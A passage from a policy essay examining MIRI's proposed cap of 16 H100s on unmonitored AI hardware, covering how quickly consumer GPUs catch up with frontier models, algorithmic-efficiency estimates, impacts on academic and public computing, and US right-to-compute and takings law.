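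MIRI accepts this because it does not consider existing models catastrophically dangerous. Barnett, who works there, acknowledges that if someone developed a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters able to run it. A leak or release of such a model could immediately make the limit of 16 too high.

### The delay before frontier performance reaches a gaming card

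In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how long it takes for a gaming card to match the best models. Its researchers picked out the strongest open-weight models that would fit on the top card of the time and fitted a line through their scores by release date. They did the same for the best models of any kind. The average gap between the two lines is the delay:

| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests | 6.3 months |
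| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' preferences between answers | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1 scored 75 percent on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Seven months later LG released EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on an RTX 5090 and scored 74 percent. By then xAI's Grok 4 had reached 87 percent.

Epoch AI thinks the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. It also assumes short conversations when estimating memory use. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Keeping a record of that many tokens takes about 15 gibibytes, which leaves an RTX 5090 with room for only about 25 billion parameters. However, an owner who tolerates slow answers can run a larger model by keeping part of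 it in the computer's main memory.

Later studies cover open-weight models of any size, including those that need a server. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, up slightly from around three months in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests that public tests make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are, and Epoch AI's figures for gaming cards come mostly from public tests.

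An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) expects a model running on one RTX 5090 to match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Adding the 3.4 months gives a delay of nearly two years between a closed model and an equally capable one on a gaming card, much longer than Epoch AI's average. A delay of six months to two years seems a safe estimate, depending on the task.

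Since September 2024, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year. If the best model a card can run is a year behind the frontier, it is about 14 points behind, nearly twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That gap may satisfy officials who want to keep a rival behind, but a model that can help make a biological weapon is no safer when a better one exists. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, since defenders with better models may find and fix security flaws before attackers use them.

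These delays also depend on large companies continuing to publish their work. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at six operations per parameter per token. For a 27-billion-parameter model trained on, say, 10 trillion tokens:

6 × 27 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That much computation is above the ceiling in MIRI's treaty and would take 16 H100s more than three years. Owners of gaming cards get better models every few months because companies such as Alibaba and Google train them on large clusters and release them for free. The treaty would cut off most of that supply, but a milder form of confinement that still let licensed data centers train such models and publish the weights would not.

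### How fast the limit would have to fall

Private owners can also train models themselves, and they will need less and less computing to do it. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a third each year to keep the same abilities out of reach. The time until it reaches a single H100 is:

16 ÷ 3ᵗ = 1, so t = ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

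MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would cover most home computers after 3.5 to 4.6 years. Raising the limit instead, as officials did with the MTOPS thresholds, would defeat its purpose.

The threefold figure is close to what older studies found. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The analysis found that the computing needed for pretraining (the first and traditionally largest stage of training) halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year.

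Newer estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6 times a year for better algorithms alone, with data and model size held fixed. An analysis based on Epoch AI's capabilities index gives six times. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho counts all stages of training and guesses 10 times, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimates, 16 to 60 times, come from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

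| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Limit falls to one H100 | Limit falls to a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 5.9 years | 8.2 to 10.8 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | 6 times | 1.5 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 10 times | 1.2 years | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| Scher, low | 16 times | 1 year | 1.4 to 1.8 years |
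| Scher, high | 60 times | 8 months | 11 to 15 months |

Scher measured how quickly other people can reproduce an existing ability with less compute, which is what matters most here. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher traced how the smallest training run that reached it shrank between 2023 and 2025. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgment was about 60-fold.

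The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic in the comments argued that the method seemed unreliable because of this spread, and that newer models were more likely to be tuned to the tests. Scher replied that nobody should rely on the exact numbers, and expects a fall of about 20 times over the next year, with a range of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast was similar, at about 13 times in a year for one ability level.

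Catching up is quick partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the computing. Distillation is possible only after someone has built the large model.

Progress may have sped up since these estimates. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures on how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code, and found that the prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This rate cannot go into the table, because the newer models may also have used much more computing. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that two years of delayed research, followed by larger training runs, could explain most of the jump.

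As hardware gets cheaper, more owners will also be able to afford as much computing as the limit allows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. At that rate, a cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $66,000 in 2030.

### Whether small clusters improve as quickly

Most of these estimates come from years in which developers were also using more and more computing, which an owner limited to 16 H100s could not do. Some improvements help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP, far beyond the runs tested, gives a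 figure of more than 20,000. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the measured progress would have been much smaller if computing had not grown.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested small runs directly. They trained models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models 3.7 times:

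12 × 3.7 ≈ 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year

At that rate, the limit would take more than four years to fall from 16 H100s to one. However, these runs were a thousandth of the size at which the treaty's monitoring begins, and the experiment left out the later stages of training that turn a raw model into a capable assistant.

Improvement also differs between subjects. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models held up well for later ones, but in mathematics the best reachable score kept rising. A regulator would have to set the threshold by whichever dangerous ability was improving fastest, and might not know in advance which that was.

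Confinement could change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have favored methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more computing each year. Under a lasting limit, they might learn to make much better use of small runs. The treaty's ban on some AI research is meant to prevent this.

The evidence supports a yearly improvement of perhaps twofold to threefold for small owners cut off from new frontier models. If frontier companies keep publishing, a tenfold improvement is more plausible, and a limit of 16 H100s would need to fall to one in little more than a year. Under the treaty, that reduction might take three or four years.

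Both figures assume that a limit of 16 H100s is only just safe today, which nobody has shown. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. If the abilities developers could already get from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 are tolerable, the limit has a hundredfold margin. That margin would last about seven years if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.9 a year, 4.2 years at a factor of three, and two years at a factor of ten.

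### Training over the internet

The calculations so far treat each small cluster separately. Developers can also train one model on machines in different places, and the start-ups that Ansari describes have done this across continents with up to 10 billion parameters. If such a model learns from a trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

That is 2 percent of the computing that went into DeepSeek-V3 and less than a thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. It is well below the treaty's ceiling but large enough to need approval.

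Barnett nevertheless counts distributed training among the main ways people could use unmonitored hardware to produce a dangerous model. If the technique improved enough, governments would have to lower the limit on cluster size or search more intrusively for joint projects, and either would burden people who weren't involved in such projects.

Matching a frontier cluster of 20,000 H100s this way would currently take 1,250 clusters of 16 chips and cost about $625 million, not counting the time lost to slow connections. A secret project of that size would be hard to pay for and even harder to hide. But better algorithms would reduce the number of clusters needed. After two years, the same job would take 13 clusters if algorithms improved tenfold each year, or about 140 if they improved threefold.

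### What a hardware limit can still control

The companies with the largest clusters also benefit from better algorithms, often more than small owners do, and they keep adding chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, which is 125,000 times the treaty's limit.

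The size of a cluster also limits how many copies of a model it can run. Sixteen H100s can run one copy of a terabyte-sized model, while 20,000 can run 1,250 copies at once. Anyone who wanted to automate a whole research program would probably need the larger cluster. A hardware limit would therefore still identify the owners most likely to build the most powerful systems, even as home computers improved.

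This is a good argument for supervising large clusters, but a poor one for a limit as low as 16. A government that only wanted to watch the leading developers could set the limit at several thousand H100s, leave universities and small companies alone, and raise the limit as the frontier moved. The low limit makes sense for a government trying to keep certain abilities out of private hands altogether, but that is also the purpose for which it would stop working soonest. Barnett concedes that controlling computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

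Some weapons already run on computers too small for any practical limit to cover. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Ukrainian forces using models with only millions of parameters on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer with about a fourteenth of the power of an H200. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Narrow systems like these depend more on suitable data than on large clusters, so a confinement law would do almost nothing to stop them.

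For MIRI, a low limit could still be worth having if it delayed superintelligence by even a few years. A government that adopted it for that reason would need to decide at the outset what to do when ordinary computers reached the limit. It could let the limit lapse, start registering home machines, or rely on the research ban to keep ordinary computers below the limit.

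## Effects on academic and open research

Most academic AI experiments need far less than the 16 H100s that MIRI's proposed treaty would leave unmonitored. But researchers usually run these experiments on shared campus clusters that exceed the limit, so universities would have to move many of their machines. The damage to research would depend on which work researchers can do remotely and how long they would wait to use someone else's chips.

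### What academic researchers have

The hardware behind published research has improved quickly but is still modest. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, searched 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology for the GPUs (graphics processors, the most common AI chips) that each one used. In 2020 the median paper with usable figures reported hardware capable of 91 trillion 16-bit operations per second. By 2025 the median was 1,248 trillion. An H100 performs 989 trillion, so:

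1,248 ÷ 989 ≈ 1.3 H100s

About 88 percent of the 2025 papers that reported a GPU count used eight GPUs or fewer. This figure includes papers from companies, which tended to use more hardware. Fewer than half of all the papers reported both the type and the number of GPUs.

Surveys of researchers show similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors and examined 5,889 accepted papers on foundation models, the large models that people adapt to many tasks. The median paper used four GPUs. Where survey answers could be compared with the papers, 46 percent of authors had used more GPUs than they disclosed, so published figures are somewhat too low.

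*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about what computing resources they could use for a single experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for several days. Only 10 percent had access to H100s, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The researchers recruited this small sample partly through social media in April 2024, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it this November.

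Companies are far ahead of universities in AI computing. Harvard has one of the strongest academic clusters, with about 1,100 GPUs, and may spend $25 million to double its capacity, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). Elon Musk's Colossus 1 cluster has 200,000 GPUs, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. Confinement did not cause this gap, and moving universities' machines into licensed data centers would not close it.

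### Small experiments on large machines

Because MIRI's proposed treaty counts chips in the same place together, four GPUs would be exempt in a professor's office but not in a campus machine room with 200 others. The University of Utah's system of 264 H200s would have to move to a shared site. Harvard's cluster might be large enough to stay if inspectors could secure the building.

The treaty's limits on training would rarely affect a typical academic project. Hao and colleagues found a median project length of 123 days. Four A100s, the chips most common in their papers, could run at half their top speed for that whole time and still stay below the lowest reporting limit of 10²² FLOP:

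4 × 3.1 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 × 10.6 million seconds ≈ 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

For most academics, the chip rules would change where the hardware is and who controls it, but not how large a model they may train. The treaty's separate ban on some AI research could be a bigger problem for them.

### What people can do remotely

Many academics already work remotely by logging in to a cluster in another building. Between 70 and 80 percent of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents used GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. None of this requires physical access to the machine, and a data center 500 miles away would work as well as one across campus if it were equally quick and cheap.

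Renting can even be the cheaper choice for a single experiment. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated how long it would take to train Pythia-1B, an open-weight model with a billion parameters. Two gaming cards costing $4,000 would take 108 days, and a $130,000 machine with four H100s would take eight. At an assumed rental price of $2 per H100-hour, the faster run would cost:

4 chips × 8 days × 24 hours × $2 = $1,536

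Owning hardware is cheaper than renting it for groups that keep their chips busy. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100s at less than $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve one from Amazon for five years. A lab that needed the machine less than a third of the time could save money by renting at the same hourly rate. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) likewise describes cloud computing as attractive for short bursts of heavy use but often too expensive for leading research.

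Long, low-priority experiments are easier to run on hardware the researcher owns. Someone with two gaming cards and little money can wait 108 days for an experiment to finish. On a shared machine, other people want the chips, and managers set time limits. Canadian researchers without a formal allocation may use idle chips on the national system, but they have no guaranteed amount, and small, short jobs usually start sooner.

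Hardware and security research is harder to do remotely. Many of the attacks that broke the sealed areas in Intel's processors needed full control of the operating system or physical access to the memory, and an operator is unlikely to allow either on a machine that other customers share. Such work often needs only one or two chips, so the 16-chip limit would usually not affect it, but studying the links between hundreds of chips requires a real cluster. Restricting this research would also work against MIRI's hope that secure chips will eventually make it unnecessary to move hardware, because outside researchers are among the people most likely to find flaws in those chips.

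Changes to system software, such as drivers or job schedulers, can crash other users' work. Funders' rules prevent the UK's Isambard computing service from offering general access for development and testing, though newcomers can apply for time to test code. Remote research on system software is still possible. Chameleon, an American research testbed, lets remote users take over whole machines and install their own operating systems. But a user with that much control could switch off monitoring software, so a licensed data center would have to monitor the machine from outside, for example through its power use and network traffic.

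Confidential data can be a reason for or against central computing. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes Prima Mente, a company that develops blood tests for dementia using patient data from Britain's National Health Service. The company chose the country's public AI supercomputer largely because it is in the UK. A domestic location would not help hospitals whose data may not leave the premises.

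### Public computing programs

Researchers who lost their own clusters could turn to publicly funded ones. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in 2024, when CSET, a Georgetown University research center, estimated its capacity as the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s. A single supercomputer, Summit, supplied 87.5 percent of that and was due to close in October 2024, which would have left the equivalent of about 625.

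Other machines have partly filled the gap. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, list five systems with H100-class chips:

456 + 136 + 80 + 608 + 80 = 1,360

The program also has roughly 870 older A100s, and other sciences use many of the same machines. The cloud company Voltage Park also promised a million H100-hours, according to NSF, which is equivalent to 114 chips running for a year. But cloud computing contributed by Amazon, Google and Nvidia was listed as "on pause" in September 2025.

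Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips of a similar class. According to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*, it supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and every call for applications was oversubscribed. The government plans to expand public AI computing to twenty times its 2025 size by 2030 (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). The EU's largest public system, JUPITER in Germany, has 23,536 chips. Small companies and beginners can use European machines through "AI factories", supercomputing centers that also provide advice and training.

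Waiting times depend mainly on how much computing someone wants:

| Route | Amount | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| US, start-up project | Capped amount for up to 3 months | Decision within 2 weeks |
| US, full project | Up to 12 months of use | Decision within 3 months, then 1 to 3 weeks of set-up |
| UK, open call of 2026 | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours | At least 38 days from deadline to start |
| EU, beginners and small companies | Small tests | 2 working days |
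| EU, experienced small companies | Up to 50,000 GPU hours | Approval in 4 working days |
| EU, AI for science | 20,000 to 90,000 node hours | 1 month of review after a deadline |
| Canada, yearly competition | At least 2 H100s for a year | About 5 months from deadline to start |

A node is one server, usually with several chips. The two quick European routes come from EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, and the scientific one from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025). The Canadian dates are the renewal dates in Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*. Even with an allocation, jobs still queue until chips are available. One of Khandelwal and colleagues' respondents sometimes waited two or three days on a university cluster, and another said waits grew much longer before conference deadlines.

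Canada has the clearest figures on unmet demand. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the national research computers, measures GPU capacity in units that count an H100 as about 12. Researchers requested 43,862 units for 2025 and received 13,673, or 31 percent, up from 21 percent the year before. The system's entire capacity was 19,475 units, equivalent to about 1,600 H100s, which would have met only 44 percent of requests. These figures overstate the shortage somewhat, because the Alliance says most applicants ask for more GPU time than they use.

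### How programs choose projects

Public programs judge projects on more than scientific quality. NAIRR reviewers also consider whether a proposal fits the program's focus areas, whether the team is ready to start and whether it has experience at a similar scale. Projects must make their results open, and every user must work through an eligible organization in the United States. The program publishes the project leader's name and a summary of the work.

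*AI open access call* (2026) sets out the rules for a British round offering up to 8 million GPU hours, equal to about 900 chips running for a year. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, and officials use the reviews to sort the proposals into three tiers, with priority for the top tier. If there is not enough GPU time for everyone in a tier, a partial lottery decides who receives it. Applicants must show that they have used GPUs before and now need more, and that their work fits priorities such as fusion energy or medical research. The government can pause a project to make room for urgent national work.

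These are sensible ways to ration a subsidy. Under confinement, though, a rejection could end any project that needed more than 16 chips and had no rental budget. The experience requirements would also make small private machines more important, because many newcomers could get their first results on them.

A university that moved its cluster under MIRI's treaty would still own the chips and could keep them out of the public queue. Smaller owners might find a separate arrangement too expensive and give up their hardware, which would increase demand for the public queue.

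Public capacity can also disappear when funding ends. Funding for Bede, a machine shared by eight universities in northern England, ran out in July 2026. Six of the universities kept it running for their own researchers, but outsiders lost their share, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). In the United States, the award behind ACCESS, the main program for sharing NSF's research supercomputers, ends in 2027. Meanwhile, NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run a permanent NAIRR (Bruch, 2026).

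### Could central access help more people?

Supporters of confinement can reply that private ownership already excludes most researchers. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming cards. A few thousand free hours on a public H100 would help this professor much more than the right to buy a cluster.

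ACCESS, a public program that offers free time on national machines, has served more than 2,000 institutions and usually approves a first project within a day, according to *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting* (2025). But free access doesn't remove the advantages of rich universities. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for about 71 percent of users and roughly three-quarters of the computing time on these machines between 2014 and 2023. Such universities have more staff to prepare applications and more experience to cite in them.

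The benefits also come from the subsidy, which doesn't require a ban. Britain opened Isambard-AI without confiscating chips, and a government could give a liberal arts college free computing time while letting Harvard keep its cluster. A ban might help indirectly if it put idle university chips into a common pool or persuaded governments to spend more, but nobody has tested either idea. Pooling also has limits, since researchers on Bede compete for the newest chips while older ones have spare capacity.

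### Does more computing lead to better research?

Longer waits would matter less if extra computing made little difference to results. Chen and colleagues found only a weak link between a paper's GPU capacity and its citations. From 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 percent of all reported GPU capacity but received 27 to 32 percent of citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, they found that ten times as much capacity went with a citation ranking 3.5 percentile points higher. Hao and colleagues found that citations were more strongly linked to total processing speed than to the number of GPUs.

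Neither result measures the effect of confinement. Well-equipped groups may receive more citations because they are famous, and a project abandoned for lack of chips never becomes a paper. Citations also miss some of what small groups contribute. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Researchers first credited its success largely to its training objective, and about three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think such corrections would come sooner if more academics could afford to train models from scratch, which is a plausible guess.

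Measurements show that academics have few chips, public programs receive more requests than they can meet, and large allocations can take months. No study has followed researchers who had to give up their own machines, so any estimate of lost discoveries is conjecture.

### From AlexNet to DeepSeek

The best-known discovery on private hardware is AlexNet, an image-recognition model that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. They trained it on two gaming cards in five to six days. It won that year's ImageNet contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up, and persuaded many researchers to switch to large neural networks. Even if both cards had run at full speed for six days, the total would have been:

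2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 518,400 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is about 1/6,000 of the treaty's lowest reporting limit. The table compares AlexNet with three later open-weight models. The training totals for Pythia and BLOOM use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Hardware | Training run | Under MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 gaming cards | At most 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | No restriction |
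| Pythia-1B, 2023 | 64 GPUs, equal to about 20 H100s | 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | Chips in a monitored site, no approval for the run |
| BLOOM, 2022 | Public supercomputer in France | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Company cluster of 2,048 H800s | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

AlexNet is therefore poor evidence against a limit of 16 H100s, but better evidence against a limit that falls until it covers home computers. If its creators had needed a public machine under today's NAIRR rules, they might have waited up to three months, or about two weeks through the start-up route, for a run of less than a week. Reviewers might also have rejected their request because neural networks were unfashionable at the time.

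Training Pythia-1B would have slightly exceeded the chip limit, but it took only 64 GPUs for three days, or about 4,600 GPU hours. That would fit within the 10,000 GPU hours that UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers newcomers in Britain. A short delay at a shared facility would probably have done the project little harm.

Open-weight developers don't always need private clusters. BigScience, an international collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, trained BLOOM on computing time that the French government granted. But such projects need a host willing to accept them. NAIRR's rule that all users work through American organizations would have kept out many of the participants, and under MIRI's proposed treaty either the American or the Chinese inspectors could have refused the training run.

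DeepSeek-V3 is the hardest case to assess. A law milder than the treaty could have let DeepSeek license its own data center, so the outcome would have depended on how quickly officials approved the site and what conditions they set. The public programs' waiting times are not a good guide to either.

### If developers stop publishing

Confinement could hurt academics more by reducing the supply of open-weight models than by moving their chips. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only 13 percent of papers focused on pretraining. About 85 percent concerned adapting or running models, and researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama family most often.

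If licensing terms kept new weights inside the data center, academics would have only the models they had already downloaded, which would gradually become outdated. The BIS rule on H200 sales to China already contains a similar restriction. A regulator could let approved researchers examine newer weights on site, but other groups would need permission to check their findings.

A law that allowed publication would avoid most of this harm. Researchers already use shared machines for open work. One British team used 50,000 GPU hours on Isambard-AI to build more than 600 financial forecasting models, and published the models and its methods. Sixteen H100s would take about 130 days to provide that many GPU hours.

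Independent developers would have fewer options than university teams. NAIRR requires an institutional email address, and the British open call requires the project leader to have a contract or other substantial relationship with an eligible organization. A hobbyist who improves open-weight models at home has neither. Today that person can add chips one at a time as money allows. Under confinement, a cluster of more than 16 H100s would be available only from a licensed company, which would set the price and check the customer's identity first.

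## Right-to-compute laws and other legal limits on a ban

An owner forced to give up a large cluster would probably go to court, and in Montana could already cite state law. In April 2025 Montana became the first state to enact a "right to compute", according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The act protects private owners of computing equipment from many state and local restrictions. It can't stop the federal government, which is much more likely than a state to confine chips. Federal constitutional rights would make confinement slower and more expensive, but they probably wouldn't rule it out.

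### The Montana test

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires restrictions on owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, networks and cryptography, so the act covers pocket calculators as well as racks of H100s. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), testimony from an internet trade association, describes a similar test as strict scrutiny. This is the strictest standard American courts apply to a law, and it requires the government to show that its purpose is of the highest importance and that no milder measure would achieve it.

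Suppose a Montana agency adopted the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's proposed treaty and ordered a start-up in Bozeman to move its 24 H100s to a licensed data center. Preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest. The agency would have more trouble showing that the move was necessary, because 24 H100s would need more than a year to reach the treaty's training ceiling. The start-up could also propose surprise inspections as a less restrictive alternative. A rule that only required inspections of clusters of 20,000 H100s would be much more likely to survive a legal challenge.

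The act's wording leaves the state some ways around the test. If lawmakers banned training runs above a certain size, such runs would arguably no longer count as a "lawful purpose". The act also says that the restrictions it covers infringe fundamental rights to property and free expression. A court could read this as a description of all restrictions, or as a condition the owner must prove before the test applies. On the second reading, the act would add little to the rights Montanans already had.

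The act's non-exhaustive list of compelling interests includes preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and stopping nuisances from data centers. An earlier draft by the Montana Legislature accepted only interests in "public health or safety", so the final version gives officials more possible justifications.

Lawmakers weakened the safety provisions before passing the act. The bill's original title called for "shutdown capabilities" where AI controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant. The final act instead requires the operator to write a risk management policy, which it may do after the system is running. The policy must take account of a recognized standard, such as the federal government's AI risk framework. The act sets no deadline or penalty and names no agency to review the policy.

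### Who backed it and who followed

Daniel Zolnikov sponsored the bill in the state senate, and the governor signed it on April 16, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Barkley and Chinault, in *Right to Compute Explained*, credit the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, with helping to pass it. The *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), has the same preamble with a blank for the state's name. Montana's act and Ohio's bill both cite an international AI standard numbered 4200, apparently a typing error for 42001.

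No other state appears to have enacted such a law by December 2026:

| State | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Similar measure | Failed in committee |
| New Hampshire | Constitutional amendment | House rejected it in January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | House passed it in March 2026; Senate sent it for further study in May |
| Ohio | HB 392 | House committee approved it in June 2026 |
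| South Carolina | H 4657 | Introduced; not moving in late April 2026 |
| Virginia | HB 1521 | Introduced; not moving in late April 2026 |

The New Hampshire bill looked likely to pass after a House committee approved it 15–0 (New Hampshire General Court, *relative to the right to compute*, 2026). The Senate committee then voted 5–0 for further study, and the official record does not include a reason. NH Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favor. Ohio's House Bill 392 had no recorded floor vote as of August (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 392*). In November, Trau reported that Ohio lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI bills (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

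### State agencies, Congress and treaties

Right-to-compute laws are most useful against agencies and local governments. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind both but expressly exempts the legislature. Montana's act covers state laws too, but a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception for AI chips. Its drafters tried to strengthen it by tying the right to the property and free-expression guarantees in the state constitution. If Montana's courts accepted that reading, future legislatures would have to respect the right. New Hampshire's proposed amendment would have put the right directly into the state's constitution, but a committee opposed it 17–0, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025).

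A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and the Montana act, by its own terms, does not affect federal laws. Montana tested this limit in 2009, when it declared that guns made and kept in the state were exempt from federal regulation. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2013 because Congress may regulate local goods that affect a national market. Federal authority over AI chips is even clearer, since manufacturers sell them worldwide.

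A treaty can override state law too, though often only after Congress passes a statute to carry it out, as the Supreme Court explained in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). Scher and colleagues cite two such statutes, a 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies and the Clean Air Act amendments that carried out the Montreal Protocol's ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. A treaty cannot override the Constitution's protections for individuals.

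Montana could still refuse to help enforce a federal ban. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case brought partly by a Montana sheriff, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local police run background checks on gun buyers. Likewise, Congress could not order a sheriff to search offices for H100s. Federal agents could search the offices themselves, but MIRI's plan depends on domestic police work to find small clusters, and a dozen uncooperative states would make that work much slower.

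For now, a state that wanted to confine chips might face federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of late 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*.

### Would owners get paid?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, a power known as eminent domain. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use this power to centralize chips. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the compensation requirement covers movable goods as well as land. Federal officials had required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to support prices, and the Court held that this was a taking even though growers kept a claim to any profits from its sale.

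If the government seized the start-up's chips outright, it would owe their market value. At MIRI's 2025 price, that would be:

24 × $500,000 ÷ 16 = $750,000

Buying 100,000 H100s at about $31,000 each would cost about $3.1 billion, which a government that feared human extinction could easily afford. Courts usually do not award compensation for lost business, so a start-up might get nothing for a product it could no longer finish.

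The treaty would be a less clear-cut case, because owners of small clusters would keep legal title to their chips and use them remotely. The start-up could argue that it had lost possession of the machines and that officials could switch them off. The government would answer that it was only regulating a dangerous use. Owners often lose such disputes. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court let Congress ban the sale of eagle feathers without paying people who already owned some, partly because they could keep them.

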